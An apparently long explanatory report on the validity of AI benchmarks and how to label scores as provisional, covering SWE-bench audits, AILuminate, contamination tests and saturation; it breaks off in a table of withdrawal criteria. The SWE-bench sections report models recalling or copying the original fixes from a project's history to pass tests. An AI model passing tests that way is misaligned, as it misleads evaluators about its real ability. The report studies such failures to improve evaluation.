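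BenchRisk adds up the points in five areas and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the benchmark has removed all known risk. Longevity is how well a benchmark keeps its value over time, for instance by staying out of training data. Intelligibility is how well users can understand the results. These are six of the 26 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Coverage | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
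|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI (first version, private set) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

Of the 26 benchmarks, only the top two in the table reach 30 for longevity. Most of the others come from academics, who have good reason to publish their test items so that colleagues can repeat the work. BetterBench awards points for publishing the items, while BenchRisk withholds points. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of scores. GPQA scores twice as high as MMLU on BetterBench but only three points higher on BenchRisk.

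The severities and the effects of mitigations are expert estimates. When five of the researchers scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.53. Three of the benchmarks, including AILuminate, share authors with BenchRisk. The researchers built their list of failure modes by examining benchmarks one at a time, starting with an early version of AILuminate, and they warn that this may favour the benchmarks they examined first. The early version scored only 41, however.

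### Quality on paper

Both systems mainly give credit for what a builder has done and documented. This makes gaps easy to find, and a buyer can learn in minutes that a benchmark comes without error bars or a way to rerun it. A high score shows that the builder followed good procedures, but the benchmark's scores may still be wrong. For example, a builder can fully describe the validation of a judge that misses half of all failures. McGregor and colleagues also plan to let builders score their own benchmarks, and they will not ask for evidence.

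The checklists need testing. Experts could re-mark random items from benchmarks with high and low checklist scores to see whether the high-scoring benchmarks contain fewer errors. McGregor and colleagues began testing the longevity score by comparing how fast models improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private ARC-AGI set, which has a high longevity score, but seven benchmarks are far too few to show that the score predicts anything.

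*InclusionMed* (2026) shows how much a review of documents can miss. A research collaboration of the same name was choosing benchmarks for an index of medical AI. It started with 388 candidates and checked them against six criteria:

- relevance to healthcare
- trustworthy data and scoring
- access and permission to use the benchmark
- coverage that the other benchmarks lack
- up-to-date content and safeguards against contamination
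- the ability to tell models apart, judged from published results

A language model did much of the reading, and people reviewed its assessments. Eight benchmarks passed.

The team then ran all eight benchmarks on the same eight models, from strong commercial systems to small open ones. It dropped a benchmark if the top three models all scored at least 85 out of 100, or if the standard deviation across the eight models was 4 points or less. Three medical knowledge tests failed the first rule, and HealthBench, a test built on health conversations, failed the second. Half of the benchmarks that had passed the review were dropped, even though the review had checked for the same property, perhaps because the published results came from older models.

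Passing these rules does not show that a benchmark is accurate. The rule about spread can even make it easier for a noisy benchmark to pass than a precise one, because random error adds to the spread. One of the four benchmarks that passed has only 22 tasks, so chance alone could give equally able models scores with a standard deviation of up to about 11 points. A better rule would compare the spread between models with the error in their scores, as the generalizability coefficient does.

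The collaboration also found that only 104 of the 388 candidates provided enough material for a direct rerun. Another 111 provided some of it, 80 restricted access, and 93 had nothing publicly available. Most medical benchmarks could not currently reach a level of evidence that required an outside rerun, although outsiders might get permission to run some of the restricted ones.

### One firm's path to "calibrated"

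The AGI Company scores recordings of AI agents at work and labels each of its measures "provisional" or "calibrated". A provisional measure produces a score, but there is not enough evidence to call the score valid. To call a measure calibrated, the firm must have checked the scorer against human labels it had held back, and published the agreement with an interval. The firm's *Validation protocol* sets out five requirements for its own measures, which are not an established standard.

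| Step | Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least two people label the same responses independently | Nobody can separate the scorer's mistakes from unclear cases |
| 2 | The scorer beats trivial comparators, such as a constant answer or a length check | A useless scorer looks good on a lopsided sample |
| 3 | The test uses labels that nobody saw while tuning the scorer | The result shows how well the scorer fits its tuning data |
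| 4 | The minimum agreement depends on what errors would cost | A conventional cut-off replaces a judgement about harm |
| 5 | Every figure has an interval and a note on what the interval covers | Readers cannot tell how uncertain the figure is |

The firm insists on the order because each result is hard to interpret without the ones before it. Suppose a scorer agrees with a person at a kappa of 0.60. If two people agree with each other at 0.62, the scorer agrees with a person about as well as another person does, and clearer instructions would help more than a better scorer. If the two people agree at 0.90, the scorer needs improvement. A minimum of 0.80 set before measuring human agreement might be higher than people can achieve.

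The steps are in the order for reading the evidence, but the builder has to set aside the labels for step 3 before any tuning begins. The order may be too strict, because a scorer that matches human labels less well than a length check does is suspect even if only one person did the labelling. The firm treats such a scorer as a candidate for removal, not as provisional.

The protocol also describes three ways to fake step 1. The second person may see the first person's labels, so their agreement measures conformity. Someone may report a level of agreement without any labels to back it up. Or the builder may choose only easy cases, on which people agree unusually well, making a sound scorer look bad by comparison.

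In step 4, the firm rejects general cut-offs, which would include Caban's minimum values of alpha. A scorer that decides whether an agent may take an irreversible action needs to be more accurate than one that picks out recordings for a person to review.

The AGI Company's *Dimension registry* records the evidence for each measure in one field and whether the firm has promoted it in another. A measure can have strong evidence and still be waiting for promotion, or be in use with no evidence. With a single field, readers could easily take "in use" to mean "validated". Anyone who promotes a measure must name the calibration record that justifies it or state in the entry that there is none.

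The AGI Company's *Trace evaluation* lists its four main measures as provisional. They cover whether an agent completed the task, asked for confirmation before risky actions, avoided wasted work and took sensible steps. A diagram in the protocol marks the calibrated level "unreachable today". Under its own rules, the firm cannot call the measures calibrated because it lacks a second set of independent labels and a labelled set that nobody has looked at. A more capable model could not supply either.

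The safety measure is supposed to check whether the agent asked before it bought, sent or deleted something, but the firm instead measures whether any harm occurred. An agent that makes a payment without asking therefore scores as safe if nothing goes wrong.

The firm also discloses that one measure is currently labelled "calibrated" because it met a shorter version of the rule, although its evidence would not meet the full version. This disclosure is unusually candid, and it shows how easily an organisation that writes its own rule can award a label that the evidence doesn't support.

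The protocol covers the scorer but not the tasks, so a measure could meet all five requirements on tasks that nobody needs done. The AGI Company acknowledges that two people are too few to estimate human error well, that the protocol has no way to verify their independence, and that the schedule for replacing a held-out set is undecided.

### Three levels put together from these proposals

The table below combines requirements from these sources, none of which offers a complete set of levels for a whole benchmark. No official body has adopted the table. The advice on definitions, prompts and versions comes mostly from the international network, the requirements for scorers from the AGI Company, and the outside rerun from InclusionMed. The idea of approving an instrument for one stated use comes from the FDA.

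| | Exploratory | Provisional | Calibrated for a stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A named construct | A written definition and a list of what the items leave out | One decision, one population and one test setup |
| Items | The builder has read them | Experts have checked the answer key | Experts have compared the coverage with actual use |
| Scorer | A description of how it works | It beats trivial comparators on labelled responses | Two people label independently, and an unopened held-out set gives the scorer's error rates |
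| Precision | One run is enough | Intervals, repeated runs and several prompt wordings | An interval that includes scorer errors and is narrow enough for the decision |
| Reruns | A record of the version and setup | Outsiders could rerun it | Outsiders have rerun it with similar results |
| What the score supports | Finding bugs and weak spots | Comparing models on the same version and setup | The stated decision |

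A benchmark must meet every requirement in a column to reach that level. The middle level is stricter than the AGI Company's "provisional", which a measure can have without any human labels. Here, "calibrated" means that the scorer's errors are known and small enough for one decision. It does not mean that item difficulties are on a common scale.

### An invented benchmark on its way up

Suppose a charity gives legal advice to tenants and wants to use a chatbot. TenantTest is an invented benchmark of 600 questions that tenants might ask. An LLM judge flags any answer with a serious error, meaning one that could cause a tenant to lose money or a home. The charity wants to know whether it can stop having a lawyer check every answer.

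TenantTest starts at the exploratory level. The builder has a definition, has read the questions, and has recorded the version and setup of a single run. The result can show which topics the chatbot handles poorly, but the charity should not base a decision on it.

To qualify the benchmark as provisional, housing lawyers check the reference answers and correct 14 of them. The builder lists the areas of housing law that the questions leave out and publishes the code. One lawyer labels 200 answers, which the builder uses to improve the judge. On those same answers, the judge's agreement with the lawyer has a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.30 for a simple program that flags any answer that cites no law.

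The builder then tests two chatbots. The judge flags 35 of chatbot X's answers (5.8%) and 71 of chatbot Y's (11.8%). It flags only X on 14 questions and only Y on 50, so the paired formula gives a difference of 6.0 points, plus or minus 2.6. Repeated runs and different prompt wordings change each result by less than a point. The charity can reasonably conclude that X makes fewer serious errors than Y, as long as the judge treats both chatbots alike, but not yet that X makes serious errors in 5.8% of its answers.

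The builder now tries for the third level. The lawyers compare the questions with a year of calls to the charity and find that the topics match well. The builder has kept 400 new answers from several chatbots unopened, and two of the lawyers label them independently. They agree on 376, and a third lawyer settles the rest. Of the 400 answers, 100 contain a serious error. The judge catches 82 of these and passes 285 of the other 300, for a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%.

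The charity also works out how accurate the chatbot has to be. A lawyer's check costs $30 per answer, and a serious error costs a tenant $1,500 on average. If the lawyers would catch every error, dropping the checks is worthwhile only when fewer than 30/1,500, or 2%, of the answers contain one. The correction for a scorer's known errors gives this rate for X:

$$\frac{0.0583 + 0.95 - 1}{0.82 + 0.95 - 1} \approx 0.011$$

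| Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | Kappa of 0.84 between the two lawyers | Yes |
| Trivial comparators | 0.78 for the judge, 0.29 for the simple program, 0 for a constant answer | Yes |
| Unopened held-out set | 400 answers, with sensitivity and specificity published | Yes |
| Outside rerun | A university team gets 38 flagged answers for X, compared with 35 | Yes |
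| Precise enough for the decision | 1.1%, plus or minus 4.0 points, where the limit is 2% | No |

TenantTest fails because its margin of 4.0 points, which includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates, is too wide to show whether X's true rate is below the limit. That rate could be anywhere from 0% to about 5%, so the benchmark stays provisional for this decision. The judge's kappa also fell from 0.85 to 0.78 on answers not used to tune it, but this did not cause the failure. The charity can still use TenantTest to choose X over Y while the lawyers continue checking answers.

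Most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of sound answers will flag about 30 of X's by mistake, so only about five of the 35 flags are likely to be real errors. The lawyers could read the 35 flagged answers. If they confirm five errors, and the judge catches 82% of all errors, the estimated rate is 5/(600 × 0.82), or 1.0%, with an upper limit of about 2.4%, which is still too high. With 1,200 questions and the same share of errors, the upper limit would be about 1.9%, just low enough for the charity to drop the checks. But the lawyers would then be part of the scorer, so the builder would have to describe and test the judge and lawyers together as a new instrument.

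## How to mark a score as provisional

The invented TenantTest benchmark was good enough for choosing between two chatbots but not for deciding whether lawyers can stop checking answers. Someone who sees only "Chatbot X: 5.8% serious errors" on a slide cannot know that. The number needs a label that people will copy along with it. The label parts suggested below are not an established standard.

| Part of the label | TenantTest example |
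|---|---|
| Instrument, version and setup | TenantTest 1.2 with version 3 of the judge; one question at a time, no web search |
| Status, and for which use | Provisional for deciding whether to drop the lawyers' checks |
| What is missing | An error rate precise enough to compare with the 2% limit; the margin is 4.0 points |
| What the score supports | Choosing between chatbots tested on the same version |
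| Uses ruled out | Sending unchecked answers to tenants; quoting 5.8% as the share of answers with serious errors |
| Review | By 1 March 2027, or sooner if the chatbot, the judge or housing law changes |

A slide has room for about one line, so the score and its provisional mark can be written as "5.8% of answers flagged (TenantTest 1.2, provisional: for comparing chatbots only, review by March 2027)".

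The benchmark's version and setup come first because one name can cover several different tests. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to evaluation settings, which often go unreported. The test items can also change. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI released version 2 of its FrontierMath benchmark in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the original 350 problems.

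Readers can't tell from the word "provisional" alone what is wrong with a score. If nobody has checked the answer key, even a ranking of models is doubtful, but the ranking may be sound if the scores are only imprecise.

### From a warning to a grade

MLCommons, an industry group, released a first version of its AILuminate safety benchmark as a proof of concept in April 2024. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) call it "preliminary" and write that it "should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems". They also withheld the names of the models they tested. Withholding the names probably protected readers better than the warning did, because nobody could quote a v0.5 score for a product.

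McGregor and colleagues describe problems the v0.5 team had found that could give users a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing them, and version 1.0 came out that December as AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, and AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) names the scorer for v0.5.

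| | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090 made from templates, all public | 12,000 confidential ones for official scores, 12,000 for practice |
| Scorer | One model, Llama Guard | Several models together, with people checking a small share |
| Tested models | Anonymous | Named |

The v0.5 prompts combined fragments such as "make a bomb" with openings such as "I want to know how to", so many of them were very similar. The drop in the number of prompts is therefore a smaller loss than it looks.

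AIwire's *MLCommons Launches AILuminate Benchmark to Measure Safety of LLMs* (2024) carried the launch announcement, which said companies could use the analysis in their decisions immediately. But Ghosh and colleagues warn that the scorer makes errors and that the error band around a result can span several grades. A result with an error band that wide is still provisional for a buyer whose decision depends on one grade.

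The grades run from Poor to Excellent. A system graded Excellent can give unsafe answers to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000. A scorer that wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand would reach that limit even if every answer were safe. The other grades depend on how a system's unsafe rate compares with that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that scorer errors matter less for these grades because they affect both rates.

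However, false alarms do not cancel out of a ratio. Suppose the true unsafe rates are 1% for the reference and 3% for the tested system, and the scorer catches every unsafe answer but also flags 2% of the safe ones. The measured rates are then about 3% and 5%, so the ratio drops from 3 (Poor) to about 1.7 (Fair).

Since v0.5, MLCommons has required anyone who publishes a score to give the version number and to state that results from deprecated versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety ...". MLCommons can enforce this by restricting the use of its trademarks, publicly correcting the record or permanently banning a system from the benchmark.

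### Cautions that readers may never see

NIST began its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to test models on data their developers have not seen. When NIST (2026) published its road map on 24 July, the programme had three tests and results from one model. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept very few outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. The later phases add more of both.

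NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme's list of frequently asked questions, cautions that with so few datasets and tasks, results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". NIST hopes that some generalisation will become possible once it has many more of both.

According to the road map, each published result will give the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty. This list omits the caution and the phase, so a reader who goes straight to the leaderboard could miss both. The phase would be a poor substitute for a status label anyway, because it describes how many tests the programme runs, which does not affect how accurate each test is.

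On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI puts the word "Flawed" directly beside the coding benchmark's name. The warning is hard to miss, but it comes with no reason and doesn't rule out any particular use. Vals AI, which also runs benchmarks, does better on its *GPQA Diamond* page. Under the label "Archived Benchmark", it explains that scores have saturated, that it no longer tests new models on the benchmark, and that it keeps the old results for the record.

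The Epoch AI page also has a dated version log. In February 2026, version 2.0.0 introduced better software around the model and new token limits, and scores rose significantly. Epoch AI retested key models, and its default chart leaves out results from before the change. Without the log, someone comparing a January score with a March score could credit the model with gains that came from the update. In each of the three later entries, Epoch AI states whether it expects the update to affect existing scores. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, which lists the benchmarks behind its capabilities index, includes the version in the benchmark's name, as in "FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)".

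### A list of what nobody has calibrated

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel et al., 2026) gives a much fuller account of what is provisional about its own instrument. The instrument rates how well developers have engineered a released version of an AI agent, from 0 to 7 stripes. LLM judges rate up to 40 capabilities, such as whether the agent's runs have a limit, and fixed rules turn the ratings into a level.

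The researchers call these rules a "provisional" convention. They list every parameter that decides a level, with its value, where it came from and what is known about its effect. Three entries, from a trial on 30 public agents, show why this is useful:

| Parameter | Value | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for how serious a weakness is | 1, 2 or 3 | Not calibrated; varying them along with other weights and credits changed at most one level |
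| Minimum rating for safety capabilities | 2 out of 3 | Lowering it to 1 changed 13 of 30 levels; nobody has validated it against actual harm |
| Material shown to the judges | At most 90,000 characters | Agreement on levels (kappa) was 0.79 with the same material and 0.09 when the material changed |

The score depends heavily on the safety minimum and the choice of material, and hardly at all on the weights, even though the weights look arbitrary. Anyone who wants to improve the instrument should therefore start with the safety minimum and the material. Readers could not have learned this from a general statement that the settings are uncalibrated.

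Naik and colleagues also rule out using a level to accept an agent for deployment, show legal compliance, rank agents in public or predict incidents. They require a report to give a range, because "a bare stripe count is not a result". The report must also include the date, the versions of the method and judges, the strength of the evidence and whether the assessor is independent.

The range matters because evidence was often missing. Of the 30 agents, 18 received a definite level and 12 received a range, such as 0 to 1. The headline figure is the lower end of the range, so nine agents appear with 0 stripes. Yet the judges rated no basic capability as absent in any agent, and most of the zeros arose because the judges had not seen a file they needed. A reader who saw "0 stripes" without the range would think the agent had failed.

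### Trial items that do not count

Exams such as the SAT try out new questions by mixing a few unscored ones with those that count. Students cannot tell which are which, so they have reason to try equally hard on all of them. The publisher uses the answers to estimate each new question's difficulty and to find faults such as a wrong answer key. It then drops the bad questions and can use the good ones in later exams.

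MLCommons does something similar for AILuminate. It keeps reserve prompts that it can move into the official set, and it watches that set for signs that a system does well only on familiar prompts. A fuller equivalent would start with trial items that never count towards the current score. A builder with 500 scored items could add 100 new ones, run all 600 in the same setup and report only the result on the 500. Once enough models had been tested, experts would review any trial item that strong models miss and weak ones get right. The sound trial items would join the next version, with an entry in the version log.

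The main risk of trying new items on commercial models is exposure, because the vendor's servers receive the items before they count toward a score. The builder could show each model a random quarter of the items, but then a quarter as many models would attempt each item, doubling the margin of error on its estimated difficulty. Running open-weight models on the builder's own machines avoids exposure, but different items may be difficult for those models.

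The same method works for scorers. A builder can run a new LLM judge alongside the current one and leave its verdicts out of the score until there is enough evidence to trust it.

### Records behind the label

A one-line label can point to a fuller record. The *Evaluation Cards* format, released in June 2026, combines information about the benchmark, the test run and the model. It replaces a loose claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with a path to the exact result: the MATH family, the collection published by the firm Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced questions, and accuracy as the metric. It also includes four signals, which cover missing settings, gaps in the documentation, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others.

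The project applied the format to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The original reports may contain some of the information missing from the database, since software collects much of it.

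The format has a field for whether a benchmark is maintained, deprecated or superseded. The field is optional, and the page omits it when it is blank, so readers cannot tell a benchmark of unknown status from one with nothing to disclose. Displaying "not stated" would solve this. The field also covers only maintenance, so a benchmark could be well maintained and still have no evidence of validity.

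*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) proposes a signed certificate for a single result, modelled on those for calibrated measuring instruments. The certificate identifies the model, software and test data, and gives the score, its interval, the method of calculation and the date by which recalibration is due.

In one example, a simulated agent's actions go through one check beforehand and another afterwards. The two checks have scores of 0.937 and 0.862, which multiply to 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The certificate is valid for ninety days. If the required score is 0.75, the action can go ahead because the whole interval is above it, but a required score of 0.80 falls within the interval, so the case would need further review.

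The certificate also shows the narrower interval, 0.773 to 0.843, that results from wrongly treating errors in the two scores as independent. With a threshold of 0.77, the action would pass on the narrower interval but need review on the correct one.

A digital signature can show who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but it isn't evidence that the score measures the right thing. An expiry date is also not enough on its own, because a vendor can update a model the day after the test. AgentStripes ends a result's validity with every new release of the agent, and requires a new assessment before anyone reuses a result more than twelve months old. A good label would give both an expiry date and the events that end the score's validity sooner.

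### Whether labels change decisions

Naik and colleagues recognise that people may read a level as a certification or quote it without its range. They say a user study would test this but have not planned one. The Evaluation Cards team asked 12 people who build, run or use evaluations what information they need. Their answers help with designing a label but do not show whether a label changes anyone's decisions. OpenAI's AGI announcement is discouraging because ARC Prize had named the harness beside each of GPT-6 Astra's scores.

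The label's effect would not be hard to test. Researchers could show the TenantTest result to staff at advice charities, with the label for half the staff and without it for the rest, and ask whether they would drop the lawyers' checks. With about 95 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share who say yes from 60% without the label to 40% with it. It could also compare the one-line label with the word "provisional" alone, to see whether the extra words matter.

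### Names that promise more than anyone checked

More people usually see a benchmark's name than its label. In SWE-bench Verified, "Verified" means that 93 software developers reviewed the items, with three reviewing each one. Epoch AI has estimated that 5% to 10% of the items are still faulty, and its page now shows "Verified" and "Flawed" next to each other.

The AILuminate grade "Good" is relative. It means that a system gives unsafe answers about as often as a reference based on the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. At least two such models therefore always get a Good or better. The standard for a Good will rise as open models improve, so the grade should be reported with a date. The hazard category for specialised advice is also narrower than its name suggests, because the scoring rules accept health advice with a disclaimer even if the advice is wrong.

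AgentStripes calls its second level "Safeguarded as built", although an agent can pass the safety requirement on documentation alone. Naik and colleagues plan to change this in the next version of the method. Sokolov and colleagues point out that the "compliance score" on their certificate is a statistical composite of accuracy, explainability and robustness. A high score does not mean that a system complies with any law.

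Plainer names would prevent some of these misunderstandings. "Answers flagged by the judge" is a better heading for TenantTest's 5.8% than "serious errors", because most of those flags are probably false alarms.

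## When an instrument should lose its status

OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It retracted that recommendation in July 2026.

### How 1,699 problems became 500

Each item in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The scorer then runs hidden tests on the fix. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can be correct and still fail.

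OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such cases. Three software developers independently rated each of 1,699 problems from 0 to 3 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI dropped any problem that received a 2 or 3 from at least one developer, which removed 68.3%, and chose the final 500 from the roughly 540 left. The best score for OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

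OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified to track whether its models were becoming able to act autonomously, one of the risks in its Preparedness Framework. It also warned at the time that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems.

### The audit of February 2026

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, they checked for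 features that the description did not specify.

That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated. The true number could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, so the known faults could account for up to 86% of its failures.

An audit of failures is also unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that wrote stronger tests for Verified and applied them to the top 30 entries. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed the original tests, and all 30 entries changed rank.

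Faulty tasks matter more as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks reject every correct answer. Those tasks cause a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half of the failures of one that scores 90%. Some faults also stay hidden until a model is good enough to run into them. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce the results of published research from its code. Once the best agents scored near the maximum, the researchers found that 15 of 45 tasks had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts.

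OpenAI also found signs that models had seen the answers to Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model recalled roughly which software version had introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, every model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much.

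### The successor and its retraction

Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages. OpenAI recommended it because the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination. That evidence addressed only one of the two complaints against Verified, and OpenAI did not audit the quality of Pro's tests until later.

The day after the recommendation to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented an audit of 100 random tasks, done with the help of Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required function. In one task, the original developers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and a solution had to reproduce the mistake to pass the tests. The post advised against switching. But the benchmark was already in wide use, and the nonprofit Center for AI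 Safety adopted it for its public dashboard, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

Leading models' pass rates on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In mid-June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the fix from a project's change history. With a different test in Pro's place, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

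OpenAI's own audit followed in July. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation.

With so many broken tasks, a score of 80.3% is higher than a model could reach on sound tasks alone:

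| Estimate | Broken tasks | Highest score from sound tasks alone | Points that must come from broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 72.6% | At least 7.7 |
| OpenAI's rounded figure | 30% | 70% | At least 10.3 |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 65.9% | At least 14.4 |

Flaws can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem the engineers named most often was weak tests. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, at least 5 of the 14.4 points in the last row came from tasks with other faults, which tend to make correct fixes fail. To pass such a task, a model has to guess what the tests require, remember the original fix or copy it. The same calculation can't show that faulty tasks raised the score on Verified, because that score, 80.9%, is below the 83.6% of its tasks that have no known fault.

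### Tests for contamination

Evaluators have several ways to look for contamination, and all of them can miss it.

| Test | Sign of contamination | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The item's text is there | Paraphrases and translations; few developers share their data |
| Completion | The model can finish an item from its opening words | Some endings are easy to guess; a model may know the answer but not the wording |
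| Likelihood | The model finds the item's exact wording unusually probable | Ordinary phrasing is probable too; the test needs access to the model's probabilities |
| Order | The model prefers the published order of the items to a shuffled one | Items that leaked one at a time |
| Fresh items | The model does worse on new items of the same kind | The new items may simply be harder |

Anand (2026) measured how often the completion test goes wrong in *How Much Is Left Matters*. Anand gave seven open models the first part of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and had them continue the text. Anand also used 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a school mathematics contest. All seven models came out before the 2026 contest, so they could not have memorised its problems.

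The usual overlap score flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22.6% of MATH-500 when the prompt contained 60% of each problem's words. The rate was 31.5% for problems with at most eight words missing and 5.5% for those with at least 25 missing. Short endings are often predictable, and many AIME problems end with a request like "Find m+n". The models completed 6.2% of the 2026 contest problems, which they had never seen, word for word when given 80% of the text, and none when given 60%. After Anand removed the problems that models from other families could also complete well, the Qwen model still stood out, with flags on 11.4% of the benchmark.

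The completion test can also miss contamination. Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek built from that model, completed only 2.6%. The second model may still benefit from the contamination even if it can no longer reproduce the wording, but Anand notes that this is not proven.

Later training can hide the evidence too. The ten detection methods covered in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) could at first detect that a model had trained on test items, but further reinforcement learning on clean material concealed it. If the test items leak during reinforcement learning, methods based on likelihood often do little better than guessing, according to *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025).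 The best method in that paper averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

If a contamination test indicates that a model has seen a benchmark's items, the result is good evidence if the evaluator has also run the test on items the model cannot have seen. Finding no contamination is weak evidence that there is none, so a benchmark whose answers are public should not keep its status for that reason alone.

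### Saturation

A benchmark without any faults can still stop being useful when the best models all score about the same. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this saturation on 60 text benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth-best, *s*₅, with the uncertainty in that gap. For a benchmark with *n* items,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}} \qquad \text{index} = e^{-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2}$$

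The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call 0.7 or more high saturation. On this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

That count depends on an unusual standard error, which divides the variance by the square root of *n* instead of by *n* so that a few huge benchmarks do not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 94% on 400 items and the fifth-best scores 90%. The index is 0.80, which counts as high. With the ordinary formula it would be 0.01, and the 4-point gap would be larger than its 3.7-point margin of error. Only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands under the ordinary formula. Their order changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so the index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one.

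Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, although this trend was not statistically significant on its own. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes benchmark size (*n*).

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, and avoiding templates did not help measurably. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable, but they were 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks seemed to last longer than others of similar age.

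Private test items did not protect benchmarks in the sample either, but only four of the benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Secrecy, which NIST also relies on in its new testing programme, mainly defends against contamination. Models can still reach the top of a secret test without having seen its items, and if the test is valid, their scores reflect real ability.

### Criteria for withdrawal

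*Deprecating Benchmarks* is the most direct proposal for deciding when a benchmark should go. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, give seven criteria:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Further gains on a test reveal little about ability |
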